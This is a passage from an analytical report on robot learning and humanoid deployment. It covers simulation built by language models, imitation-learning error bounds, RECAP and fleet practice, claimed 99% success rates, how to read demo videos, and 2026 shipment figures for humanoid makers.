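Language models can also help make the robot data that specialised policies need. 机器之心 describes how Lingxiao Guo gave Astra images of a robot demonstration from several angles, along with the recorded movements. Astra worked out the camera positions, reconstructed the scene, estimated its physical properties and rebuilt it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The resulting simulation could replay the robot's movements and simulate contact.

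A policy could then practise in the copy and return to the real scene, much as the door-opening robots did with doors reconstructed from video. 徐 describes a student who gave Astra a single instruction and left it in a simulator for a day and a half. Astra trained a policy that made a simulated robot hand spin a pen. Tsui and colleagues likewise suggest using their successful programs to generate demonstrations for VLAs.

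This saves the work of building simulations, but the reality gap remains, because images alone don't reveal how slippery an object is.

### What robot data is still for

Better reasoning seems to reduce the need for demonstrations that show what to do. Astra didn't need hundreds of examples to learn that the block belonged in the bowl, or that a split stem would fit once the ends were together. This could matter most for unusual chores that nobody has recorded data for. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on specially made 3D data. 徐 reports that observers disagree over whether Astra's spatial ability came from such data or from learning to write code.

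Contact and precise movement remain harder, and delay is only part of the reason. Even with the simulator paused during its responses, Claude failed most kitchen tasks. It also failed to insert a peg even when given exact positions. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts on a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which uses tasks that are easy to understand but require careful alignment and rotation.

The best evidence that reasoning can also help with contact comes from TacTalent, a system developed at Tsinghua. Its developers gave Astra a few demonstrations instead of fine-tuning a policy for the tasks, and showed it touch readings as images alongside the camera pictures. According to 徐, average success on a benchmark of touch-based tasks rose from 76.3% with vision alone to 93.8%, and success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. When the key jammed, Astra compared the readings from the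 two sides of the gripper to work out which way it was blocked, then changed direction.

A jammed key stays in place while a model computes its next move, but a slipping glass keeps moving. The need for robot data therefore seems to be shifting towards contact that is too fast or too delicate for a model to correct one step at a time. Repeating Robocurve's puzzle test with touch readings and no time limit would help show how much of the problem is speed. Some in the industry expect general models to overcome their weaknesses once developers train them on enough data about physical contact, but someone would still have to collect that data from robots or people.

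## Making success repeatable

If a robot tries to fold a towel every two minutes and succeeds 95% of the time, it fails about once every 40 minutes. Someone has to stay nearby all day to free it if each failure leaves it stuck. A robot that succeeds with probability *p* completes *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before its first failure, which is 19 items at 95%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%.

### Sixty-one steps in a row

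Jobs with many steps are less forgiving, because the chance of completing *n* independent steps is *p*ⁿ, as in the calculation about tidying toys. Figure's Helix 02 performed 61 actions in its dishwasher demonstration. At 99% per action, a robot would finish such a sequence only about 54% of the time:

0.99⁶¹ ≈ 0.54

To finish the task 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.8% of its actions, so developers would have to remove more than four-fifths of the remaining errors.

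Retrying failed actions can work as well as making fewer mistakes. If the robot gets one more attempt at each failed action, with the same 99% chance of success, it finishes 99.4% of its jobs. But it has to notice the failure first, and it can't retry after some failures, such as smashing a glass.

### How imitation errors compound

Steps in a real task aren't independent, because one mistake often makes the next more likely. If the gripper lands two centimetres to the side of a towel's corner, the resulting view appears in few demonstrations, and the policy's next movement can take the robot even further from its training data.

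*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator encountered. Over *T* decisions, it would make about *T*ε mistakes if no mistake affected the next decision. But each mistake can take the policy off course and spoil up to *T* decisions, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as *T*²ε.

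π0 makes a decision every half second, or 240 in a two-minute job. With ε at 0.1%, *T*ε is 0.24 mistakes and *T*²ε is about 58. The second number is a worst case, and a robot that can recover from mistakes will do much better.

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy acts, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The training program adds these answers to the original demonstrations, retrains the policy on all the data and repeats the process. The policy therefore learns from the situations its own mistakes create. The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

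With enough rounds, the extra cost of the policy's mistakes grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A crumpled towel takes a few seconds to smooth out, so *u* is small. A dropped glass can ruin the whole job, so *u* is about as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before.

### Corrections from people

Because an expert can't easily write down the right joint angles for thousands of images, a person usually watches the real robot and takes control when it is about to fail. The program then trains on those corrections.

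*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured the benefit of corrections on five tasks with two-armed AgiBot robots: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Adding corrections raised the average to 81.0%.

As more robots and corrections were added, the gains levelled off on two of the tasks and reversed on the stool task, possibly because the operators couldn't watch so many robots properly. Corrections from only one robot could leave a policy worse than before, perhaps because it learned the quirks of that robot and its operator.

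### RECAP, step by step

Physical Intelligence's RECAP combines corrections with reinforcement learning on the real robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, which works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts they take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. If the attempt looks likely to fail, it predicts a very low value.
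3. The training program calculates each movement's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function expected.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program labels the movement "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it labels it "Advantage: negative". People's corrections always get the positive label.
5. The VLA trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input. When the robot is working, the label is always positive.

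The reward *r* is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. The advantage over the next *N* steps is

*A* = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ)

where *n* = *N* and *V*(*o*) is the value that the network predicts from observation *o*. Suppose it expects a towel to take another 1,000 steps, so *V* is −1,000. The robot pinches the corner cleanly, and 50 steps later the network expects only 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If it misses the corner and the network then expects 1,020 more steps, the advantage is −70.

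The labels let the model learn from failed attempts without copying their mistakes, much like the quality scores Physical Intelligence later used for π0.7. They also mark the good parts of an attempt as good, even if it failed at the end. When Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same data, RECAP folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour than either.

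### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues mainly measured throughput, the number of successful jobs per hour. Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which they scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

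Most of the throughput gain must have come from speed. If success rose from 80% to 90%, for example, the failure rate would halve, but the robot would complete only an eighth more jobs from the same number of attempts. The rest of the gain must have come from shorter attempts, including fewer that ran until the time limit. Corrections alone are a poor way to make a robot faster. Amin and colleagues note that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts can't use corrections to improve subtle things such as overall speed.

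The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput there fell after the first round but was twice its starting level after the second.

RECAP could also remove a specific error. The robot often folded one orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

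In longer runs, the robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show endurance, but Amin and colleagues don't give success rates for them. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene between them.

### Practice from a whole fleet

Robots in a fleet can share experience, so one robot's mistake improves the policy for all of them. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed AgiBot robots to one policy for eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. In four hours the robots produced about 60 hours of data. A central computer used the data to update the policy and sent new versions back to the robots as they worked.

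Like RECAP, the method learns from failures as well as successes, but its second network scores possible movements directly, and training shifts the policy towards movements with higher scores. The average score across the eight tasks was 95%. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes, it was 91%, compared with 77% for Wang and colleagues' own multi-task version of RECAP. The long-task scores average the individual steps, with half marks for a step that needed a retry, so 91% isn't the rate at which the robots completed whole tasks, such as serving tea.

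*Learning from Fleet Experience* used no new corrections. The robots started with the policies that averaged 81.0% and practised by themselves, while people only marked the results and reset the scene. After a failure, the program took up to three seconds of recording from just before the attempt went wrong. It then searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more often on the movements the robots had made in those moments.

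Average success rose to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six human operators controlling the robots remotely succeeded at the same tasks about 81% of the time.

The largest fleet, 96 robots, packed a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or two failures in 120 attempts. Success reached only 86.7% with 16 robots, and the policy got worse with eight. Every robot practised for the same time, so the larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of fleet size and data. Data alone wasn't enough, since the 16-robot fleet reached only 64.2% when it trained on all successes equally, without searching for relevant ones.

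The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding lunch, which is about 660 robot-hours. A robot had a fault every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept running, and faults took up only 1.3% of the total robot time.

The study also ran its own version of RECAP, which averaged 11.5 percentage points lower across the five tasks. On phone packing it ended at 75.0%, below the policy it started from. But this version had only one round of training, whereas the success rate of Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robot was still rising in its second round.

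These fleets were practising, so someone had to unpack every phone after it was packed. In paid work, the next phone would arrive anyway, so resetting would take less effort. Someone would still have to tell the program which boxes were packed correctly.

### Three reports of 99%

Several companies now report success rates of about 99%, under very different conditions. Sunday (*ACT-2 Preview*, 2026) and Generalist AI report results for their own models, and the results for Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1 come from Rivière and Denain. A dash marks a missing figure.

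| Model | Task | Setting | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Fold a napkin | Company test over 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of a person's speed |
| GEN-1 | Fold a box | No new place reported | 99% | 12.1 seconds |
| GEN-1 | Pack a phone into a case | No new place reported | 99% | 15.5 seconds |
| GEN-1 | Service a robot vacuum cleaner | No new place reported | 99% | – |
| ACT-2 | Fold and stack a garment | Unfamiliar homes | 99.1% (778 of 785) | 2 minutes 13 seconds (median) |

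DYNA-1 controlled a pair of arms. They had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). Separating one napkin from the stack is hard, and the robot has to recover when it picks up several (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that other models often got into states they couldn't recover from and levelled off at around 80% on complex tasks.

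Reports of the total vary from over 700 napkins to over 850. At 850, a 99.4% success rate means about five bad napkins. None of them stopped the robot or required a person to step in, which matters more for a night shift than the exact percentage. The robot's speed, given as 60% of a human's, is harder to interpret. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours takes 102 seconds each, which implies that a person would need about a minute per napkin, and that seems slow.

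GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also learned from its own practice and became faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks.

Generalist AI also reports long runs without intervention, from 86 T-shirts to more than 1,800 packed blocks. Even if the robot folded all 86 T-shirts successfully, the run is weak evidence of a 99% success rate. A robot with a true success rate of 97% would fold 86 in a row about 7% of the time, and a company can also choose which run to show. A run of 1,800 successes would be much stronger evidence, because a robot with a 99% success rate would almost never achieve one.

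Faster robots also need higher success rates. At 12.1 seconds per box, a robot that never paused would fold almost 300 an hour, and a 1% failure rate would spoil about three of them. Generalist AI acknowledges that some work needs a success rate above 99% and that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed said that warehouse robots that pick up and move items already exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%.

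ACT-2's test was the most varied. The garments started in baskets or crumpled piles, and the robot worked from different sides of the bed. Sunday used the same model throughout and collected no data in the homes beforehand. It excluded socks, underwear and accessories because people usually pair, sort or hang these instead of folding them. One of the seven failures was a blouse, and the test included only 19 blouses, so the success rate for less common garments is uncertain.

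### Towels, garments and laundry baskets

Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in 62% of its towel attempts, but each attempt involved four towels, which implies a success rate of about 89% per towel. ACT-2 succeeded on 99.1% of garments, so Helix 2.5's estimated failure rate per item is still about 12 times ACT-2's. At its reported rate, ACT-2 would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Helix 2.5.

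极客公园 warns against comparing the two results directly. Towels and clothes pose different problems, and Figure's robot had to balance on two legs and meet a time limit.

A household may judge the robot by whole baskets rather than single garments. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold a basket of 20 without a failure about 84% of the time, taking about 46 minutes. The failures in the other 16% of baskets would be a small nuisance if each meant one badly folded shirt, but would matter more if the robot stopped halfway and left the rest unfolded.

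### Reliable in a new place

Among these results, ACT-2 provides the clearest evidence of high reliability in places new to the robot. Dyna may come close. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Dyna's chief executive, Lindon Gao, says in The Robot Report that the robots work in new environments without additional data. Success rates from the first day at each site would be a good test of that claim.

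GEN-1's results and DYNA-1's napkin run show reliability but don't measure how well it carries over to new places. The 96-robot study showed that a policy can work on robots that weren't used to train it, but those robots were the same model, and the study didn't test new places either. Helix 2.5 and π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes but failed much more often than ACT-2. RECAP's two hours of laundry in a new home suggest that practice can help there too, but without a success rate it's hard to say how much.

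Sunday's own experiments suggest why robots often have one of these abilities without the other. Sunday gave models different amounts of pretraining on data recorded from people, then the same extra training on folding. Without pretraining, the model succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in new ones. With one-eighth of the pretraining data, it succeeded 100% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in new ones. With all the data, it succeeded 100% of the time in both. Each rate comes from 50 attempts, so a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as 93%.

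Pretraining therefore lets Sunday fix failures at its own site and expect the fixes to work in other homes. Data quality also mattered. The model succeeded 75.6% of the time with an eighth of the data, selected for quality, but 64.1% of the time with half the data, selected without regard to quality.

ACT-2 has shown this combination for only one household job. Sunday says the same base model is learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but hasn't yet tested those skills to the same standard.

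## Where humanoids and other learning robots are working

Most of the success rates so far come from developers' own tests. It is harder to find out what robots do for customers, because announcements often mix up shipped robots, robots in trials, and robots doing paid work without a remote operator. A shipped robot may be dancing in a shopping centre or recording training data, and one in a trial may be doing real work but with engineers standing beside it.

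### Epoch AI's five stages

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated the best robots available on 14 tasks, whatever their shape. They left out robots that follow a script or need a person at the controls. Their scale has five stages:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings.
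4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

All three navigation tasks, such as delivering food, had reached one of the last two stages, but only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks had. The table compares the ratings of those 11 tasks with newer results described in earlier sections of this report. A dash means those results give no clear reason to change the rating.

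| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production deployment | – |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | – |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | – |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | GEN-1 packed a phone into a case 99% of the time |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | AgiBot robots assembled a stool they had trained on |
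| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | ACT-2 folded 99.1% of garments in unfamiliar homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Helix 2.5 made 67% of beds in unfamiliar homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | – |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | – |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | – |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | S1 cooked a pancake after watching a video |

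The ratings for furniture assembly and cooking now look too low, probably by one stage each. In February, the best furniture robot only held planks in place while a person screwed them together. The AgiBot robots assembled a whole stool, though they still wouldn't meet Rivière and Denain's standard, which requires a piece of furniture the robot hasn't trained on. Cooking got a low rating partly because no robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations, which S1 has since attempted.

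Laundry is closest to the pilot stage. It missed that stage in February because robots had shown little ability to fold new types of clothing and none folded the full range of ordinary clothes commercially. ACT-2's test weakens the first objection, but it was a company trial, so it doesn't affect the second.

Rivière and Denain's main finding was that transfer, their term for generalisation, separates demonstrations from deployment. Warehouse robots can work without much transfer because the owner can design the building around them. Household robots need more because their owners won't want to retrain them after buying something new, such as a different duvet.

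They considered speed a smaller problem. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, it would do nearly seven hours of human work at a third of a person's speed, or two hours at a tenth.

Transfer has improved since February, but mostly one chore at a time. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88%. ACT-2's failure rate is under 1%, but on a single chore rather than the many covered by Stanford's figure.

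### How to read a demonstration video

Much of the public evidence about robots is video that their makers filmed and edited. Rivière and Denain found several common ways such videos can mislead.

Some bedroom-tidying videos run at up to ten times normal speed, so a one-minute clip can contain ten minutes of work. Skild AI's earbud video changes speed partway through, which makes the robot's true pace hard to estimate. Viewers can roughly check a video's speed if it shows a person walking past or water pouring in the background.

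Cuts between clips can hide failures. If a robot succeeds in only one attempt in five, a company that films ten attempts will get at least one success about 89% of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A short clip shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. Figure's hour-long uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages is more useful because it shows the robot's accuracy, about 95%, and its speed, roughly a quarter of an average worker's.

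Remote control is harder to spot, because skilled teleoperation can look just like a good policy. Rivière and Denain judged that NEO didn't appear to be autonomous in 1X's video of it watering plants. Viewers can look for an explicit statement that nobody controlled the robot at any point in the video. Loki Robotics reported running its wheeled cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but said that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

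People can also make the task easier before filming starts, or put everything back between attempts. In the furniture demonstration, the last plank had special handles. The cooking robot Zippy received ingredients that someone had already peeled and cut. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Viewers can learn more if the objects start in visibly different positions each time, and if someone other than the developer chooses them.

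### Sixteen thousand humanoids in three months

The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure of about 16,000 installations for all of 2025.

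The International Federation of Robotics counts about 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories, mostly arms that follow fixed programs. The 38,000 humanoids equal less than 1% of that number, and most of them didn't go to factories.

Counterpoint Research (2026) gives a more detailed account of the first half of the year:

| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Market share | Main uses |
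|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 9,700 | 43% | Performances, visitor services, research, data collection, some factory work |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 | 31% | Research and education |
| Galbot | Over 1,100 | 5% | Pharmacies and factory work |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 | 4.4% | Car and electronics factories |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | 2.9% | Data collection and training centres |

The top five companies by shipments are all Chinese. Leju came fifth with 650 robots, so by Counterpoint's count no company outside the top five, including Figure, 1X, Tesla and Boston Dynamics, shipped more than that. A count of shipments may miss robots that a maker keeps for its own use.

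Entertainment, performances, research and data production accounted for more than 60% of all shipments. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Manufacturing, warehousing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, fewer than one for every thousand industrial robots already in factories. Some of these were on trial, so even fewer were doing routine paid work.

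Some of the demand for humanoids comes from the data problem. China's training grounds buy them to record demonstrations, and laboratories buy them to develop policies. These sales bring in revenue, but they don't show that a robot can do a job for less than it costs to employ a person. Performances also bring in revenue, but dancing requires little use of the hands.

Most of the third quarter's growth also came from robots working outside factories, serving the public in parks, shops and other venues, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Guiding visitors or handing over a drink can be useful, but it usually demands less precision than assembling a car.

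Other research firms categorise the robots differently. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of first-half shipments. That seems to contradict Counterpoint, but "commercial" may include performances and guided tours. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported earlier in the year that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. Adding Counterpoint's share for service and guidance to its shares for entertainment, research and data gives about 80%, which is fairly close to IDC's figure.

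The total number of humanoids shipped is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's count as nearly 25,000. The counts may differ in whether they include wheeled robots or small models. In every count, shipments grew several-fold in a year and China made nearly all of the robots.

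Forecasts of factory use have been optimistic. In January, Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported Counterpoint's projection that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for about 72% of annual humanoid installations by 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing together took 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in little more than a year to meet that projection. By August, Counterpoint expected industry and services together to become the main source of demand over the next five years.

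### Figure loads 90,000 parts at BMW

Unusually, Figure published enough numbers for readers to check its trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two Figure 02 robots took part over 11 months.

Each cycle went like this:

1. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts from racks or bins.
2. It placed three parts on a fixture, with 2 seconds to position a part to within 5 millimetres.
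3. Conventional six-axis robot arms welded the parts and passed them to the main production line.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 25 working weeks, so the robots were in regular operation for about half of the 11-month deployment.

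The average rate was

90,000 ÷ 1,250 = 72 parts an hour

That is 24 sets of three parts an hour, or one set every 150 seconds. BMW's line required a full cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. With 84-second cycles, the robots could have loaded almost 161,000 parts in the same time. They may still have met the requirement, because the recorded hours may include time when the line stopped or a robot waited for the fixture.

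Figure's two other targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles during each shift, and never to need a person to pause or reset the robot. At the average rate, a shift had about 240 cycles, so the accuracy target allowed two failures. Figure doesn't say whether the robots met either target, but it mentions logging "every intervention", which suggests that people sometimes had to step in.

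The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space without overheating, and it contained a circuit board that relayed signals between the wrist motors and the main computer. In Figure 03, each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the computer, without such a board.

BMW considered the pilot successful enough to continue. Torka describes the next job, sequencing, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and Figure 03 has to pick them out and place them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A wheeled transport robot or an automated tugger train then takes the trolley to the line. Sequencing is common in car plants, so a robot that did it well could work in many places.

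This second project counts as a trial, though reports differ on how far it has got. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the work a "first demonstration", and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* says BMW is testing where humanoids can add value. The headline of a Russian newspaper article, *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (Сергеев, 2026), says instead that BMW has given humanoids jobs. Neither company's announcement gives a speed, a success rate or the number of interventions for sequencing.

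Figure's work in homes is at an earlier stage, since the company rented the 30 homes where it tested Helix 2.5. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, is now promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes. Letting customers choose the homes and chores would be a good test of that promise.

### NEO and its remote operators

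1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries to American homes in 2026. For chores that NEO hadn't learned, owners could book a 1X employee to control the robot remotely. The employee would see the home through NEO's cameras, so 1X offered controls such as blurring people and marking rooms off limits.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and didn't see it do anything autonomously. That was more than a year ago, and 1X has since developed the video-based control described earlier. But her test shows why a delivered NEO shouldn't count as an autonomous worker unless 1X reports how much of its work people do remotely.

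Remote help lets 1X offer a useful service while it collects demonstrations in real homes. This partly solves the problem that robots need data to do useful work and need to do useful work to gather data. But each hour of remote control takes an hour of someone's time, and customers have to let a stranger see into their homes.

The most informative measure would be the share of NEO's working time spent under remote control, reported separately for homes that have had the robot for a month and for a year. If learning from remote work succeeds, that share should fall as the robots gain experience. It could also fall because owners had given up on difficult chores, so 1X would also need to report which chores NEO was doing.

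1X also plans to put its robots in workplaces. In December 2025 it agreed with its investor EQT to make up to 10,000 NEOs available between 2026 and 2030 to companies that EQT owns. The agreement doesn't guarantee that those companies will want them. Counterpoint's count implies that 1X shipped at most 650 robots in the first half of 2026.

### Tesla's missed targets

In March 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla employees that the company aimed to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint estimated that Tesla had nearly 5% of installations, which would be about 800 robots at most.

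In January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus was not yet doing much work in Tesla's factories. Tesla still confirmed plans to mass-produce the robot at its plant in Fremont, California, where Optimus production would take over space used to build two car models.

According to reports from unnamed sources, Tesla now makes hundreds of Optimus robots a week. If they are right, production has since grown and could be approaching that of the market leader, AgiBot, whose first-half shipments averaged about 370 a week. But Musk forecasts that outside customers will have to wait about another year, and Tesla seems better at building robots than at finding work they can do reliably.

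Keeping Optimus robots inside Tesla lets engineers repair a worn hand the same day and lets the company choose jobs that suit the robot, but it also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. A repeat order from a company with no stake in Optimus would be much better evidence than a production target.

### Atlas waits for its factory job

Boston Dynamics introduced the production version of Atlas in January 2026. It said it had already committed all of that year's robots to Hyundai, its majority owner, and to Google DeepMind, which works with it on the robot's AI models. Hyundai planned to start using Atlas to sequence parts at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, and to assemble components by 2030. It also announced a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year.

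Those plans leave about two years for training and testing before routine work begins. Starting with sequencing makes sense, as it did at BMW, because the parts vary in position but the robot doesn't have to assemble them, which would require more dexterity.

Boston Dynamics already has another robot in commercial use. Stretch, which has one large arm on a wheeled base, unloads heavy boxes from containers in warehouses, including some run by the clothing company Gap. Rivière and Denain estimate that it works faster than a person. It is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

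### What Unitree sells

Unitree sells far more humanoids than the American companies, but mostly to people who want to study or program them. Its best-selling model is the small G1, which Rivière and Denain list at $13,500. The G1 is popular in research and education, and was used in the door-opening experiment described earlier. A university can buy one and train its own policy without designing the robot itself.

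This makes Unitree's business different from Figure's. A laboratory may consider a G1 a good purchase even if it falls over regularly, since finding out why it falls may be part of the research, but a factory manager would consider the same robot a failure. According to Counterpoint Research, Unitree has been consistently profitable and has listed its shares in Shanghai, so selling robots to researchers can support a humanoid maker before the robots can do ordinary work.

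Omdia's estimates of Unitree's sales have also varied. In January 2026, TechNode reported a count of 4,200 humanoids for 2025, and by June Fortune was reporting over 5,000. Either number is many times what Figure or Tesla shipped.

### Factories, pharmacies and warehouses

AgiBot sells robots for both entertainment and factory work. Companies in China rent its X2 for performances. Counterpoint Research reports that groups of its G2 robots work on production lines for the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car component maker Joyson Electronics. Counterpoint doesn't give success rates or say how often people have to help the robots.

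UBTECH is more focused on industry. It now aims to ship 5,000 of its Walker S humanoids in 2026, up from an earlier target of 2,000 to 3,000. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all types in the first half, so it would need to ship at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to meet the target. Some Walkers go to training centres, such as the one in Zigong, rather than to production lines.

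Galbot's robots fetch medicines in automated pharmacies as part of a project with the delivery company Meituan. Pharmacies are a good early workplace for robots because the boxes are rigid, the shelves don't move and the stock is known. Galbot also announced a successful test in March 2026 on production lines at CATL, the Chinese battery maker.

One of the strongest reports of humanoids doing precise factory work comes from CATL. Rivière and Denain write that, according to the company, robots there plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag as the robot moves them, but the sockets are easy to reach, unlike those inside a PC case.

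In the United States, Agility Robotics has one of the clearest cases of paid work. Its humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO. *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), from the market research site New Market Pitch, says that GXO pays for this as a service. Moving totes is a narrow job, and their regular shape makes them easy to grasp. But unlike a visitor at a trade fair, a paying customer has a reason to complain when the robot stops.

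GXO is also working with Apptronik, another American humanoid maker. Robotics & Automation News's *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement to test Apptronik's Apollo robot in picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes, starting in 2027. The companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, if the trials meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. For comparison, AgiBot shipped about 1,000 robots every 19 days in the first half of 2026.

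### Do factories need legs?

Some of the most successful learning robots don't look human. Amazon's Vulcan is an arm that takes items from storage pods and puts others into them. It can handle a book, a bottle or a bag of sweets without crushing it, and it completes each operation about as quickly as a person. When it can't handle an item, it requests human help. Rivière and Denain give this kind of work their highest rating, although Vulcan is fixed in place and works in an area without people.

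Vulcan avoids many of a humanoid's problems. It can't fall over, doesn't need a battery and always sees the shelves from the same place. Amazon also has more than a million other robots, over 26 times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these robots have limited autonomy and do simple jobs such as moving goods.

Rivière and Denain conclude that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. Factories already use specialised machines for many repetitive tasks, and perhaps few of the jobs people still do depend mainly on skilled hands. A more general robot could still help smaller businesses that can't afford to build a production line around one product. In The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), experts likewise warn that humanoids may not make factories as efficient as their supporters expect.

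Figure argues that sequencing at BMW needs a humanoid because fixed machines and ordinary robot arms can't do every step. The robot has to reach into containers, step sideways while holding a part in both hands, place the part in a narrow slot and then pull a heavy metal cart. Figure is probably right about an arm bolted to the floor, but it doesn't compare its robot with one that has two arms on a wheeled base.

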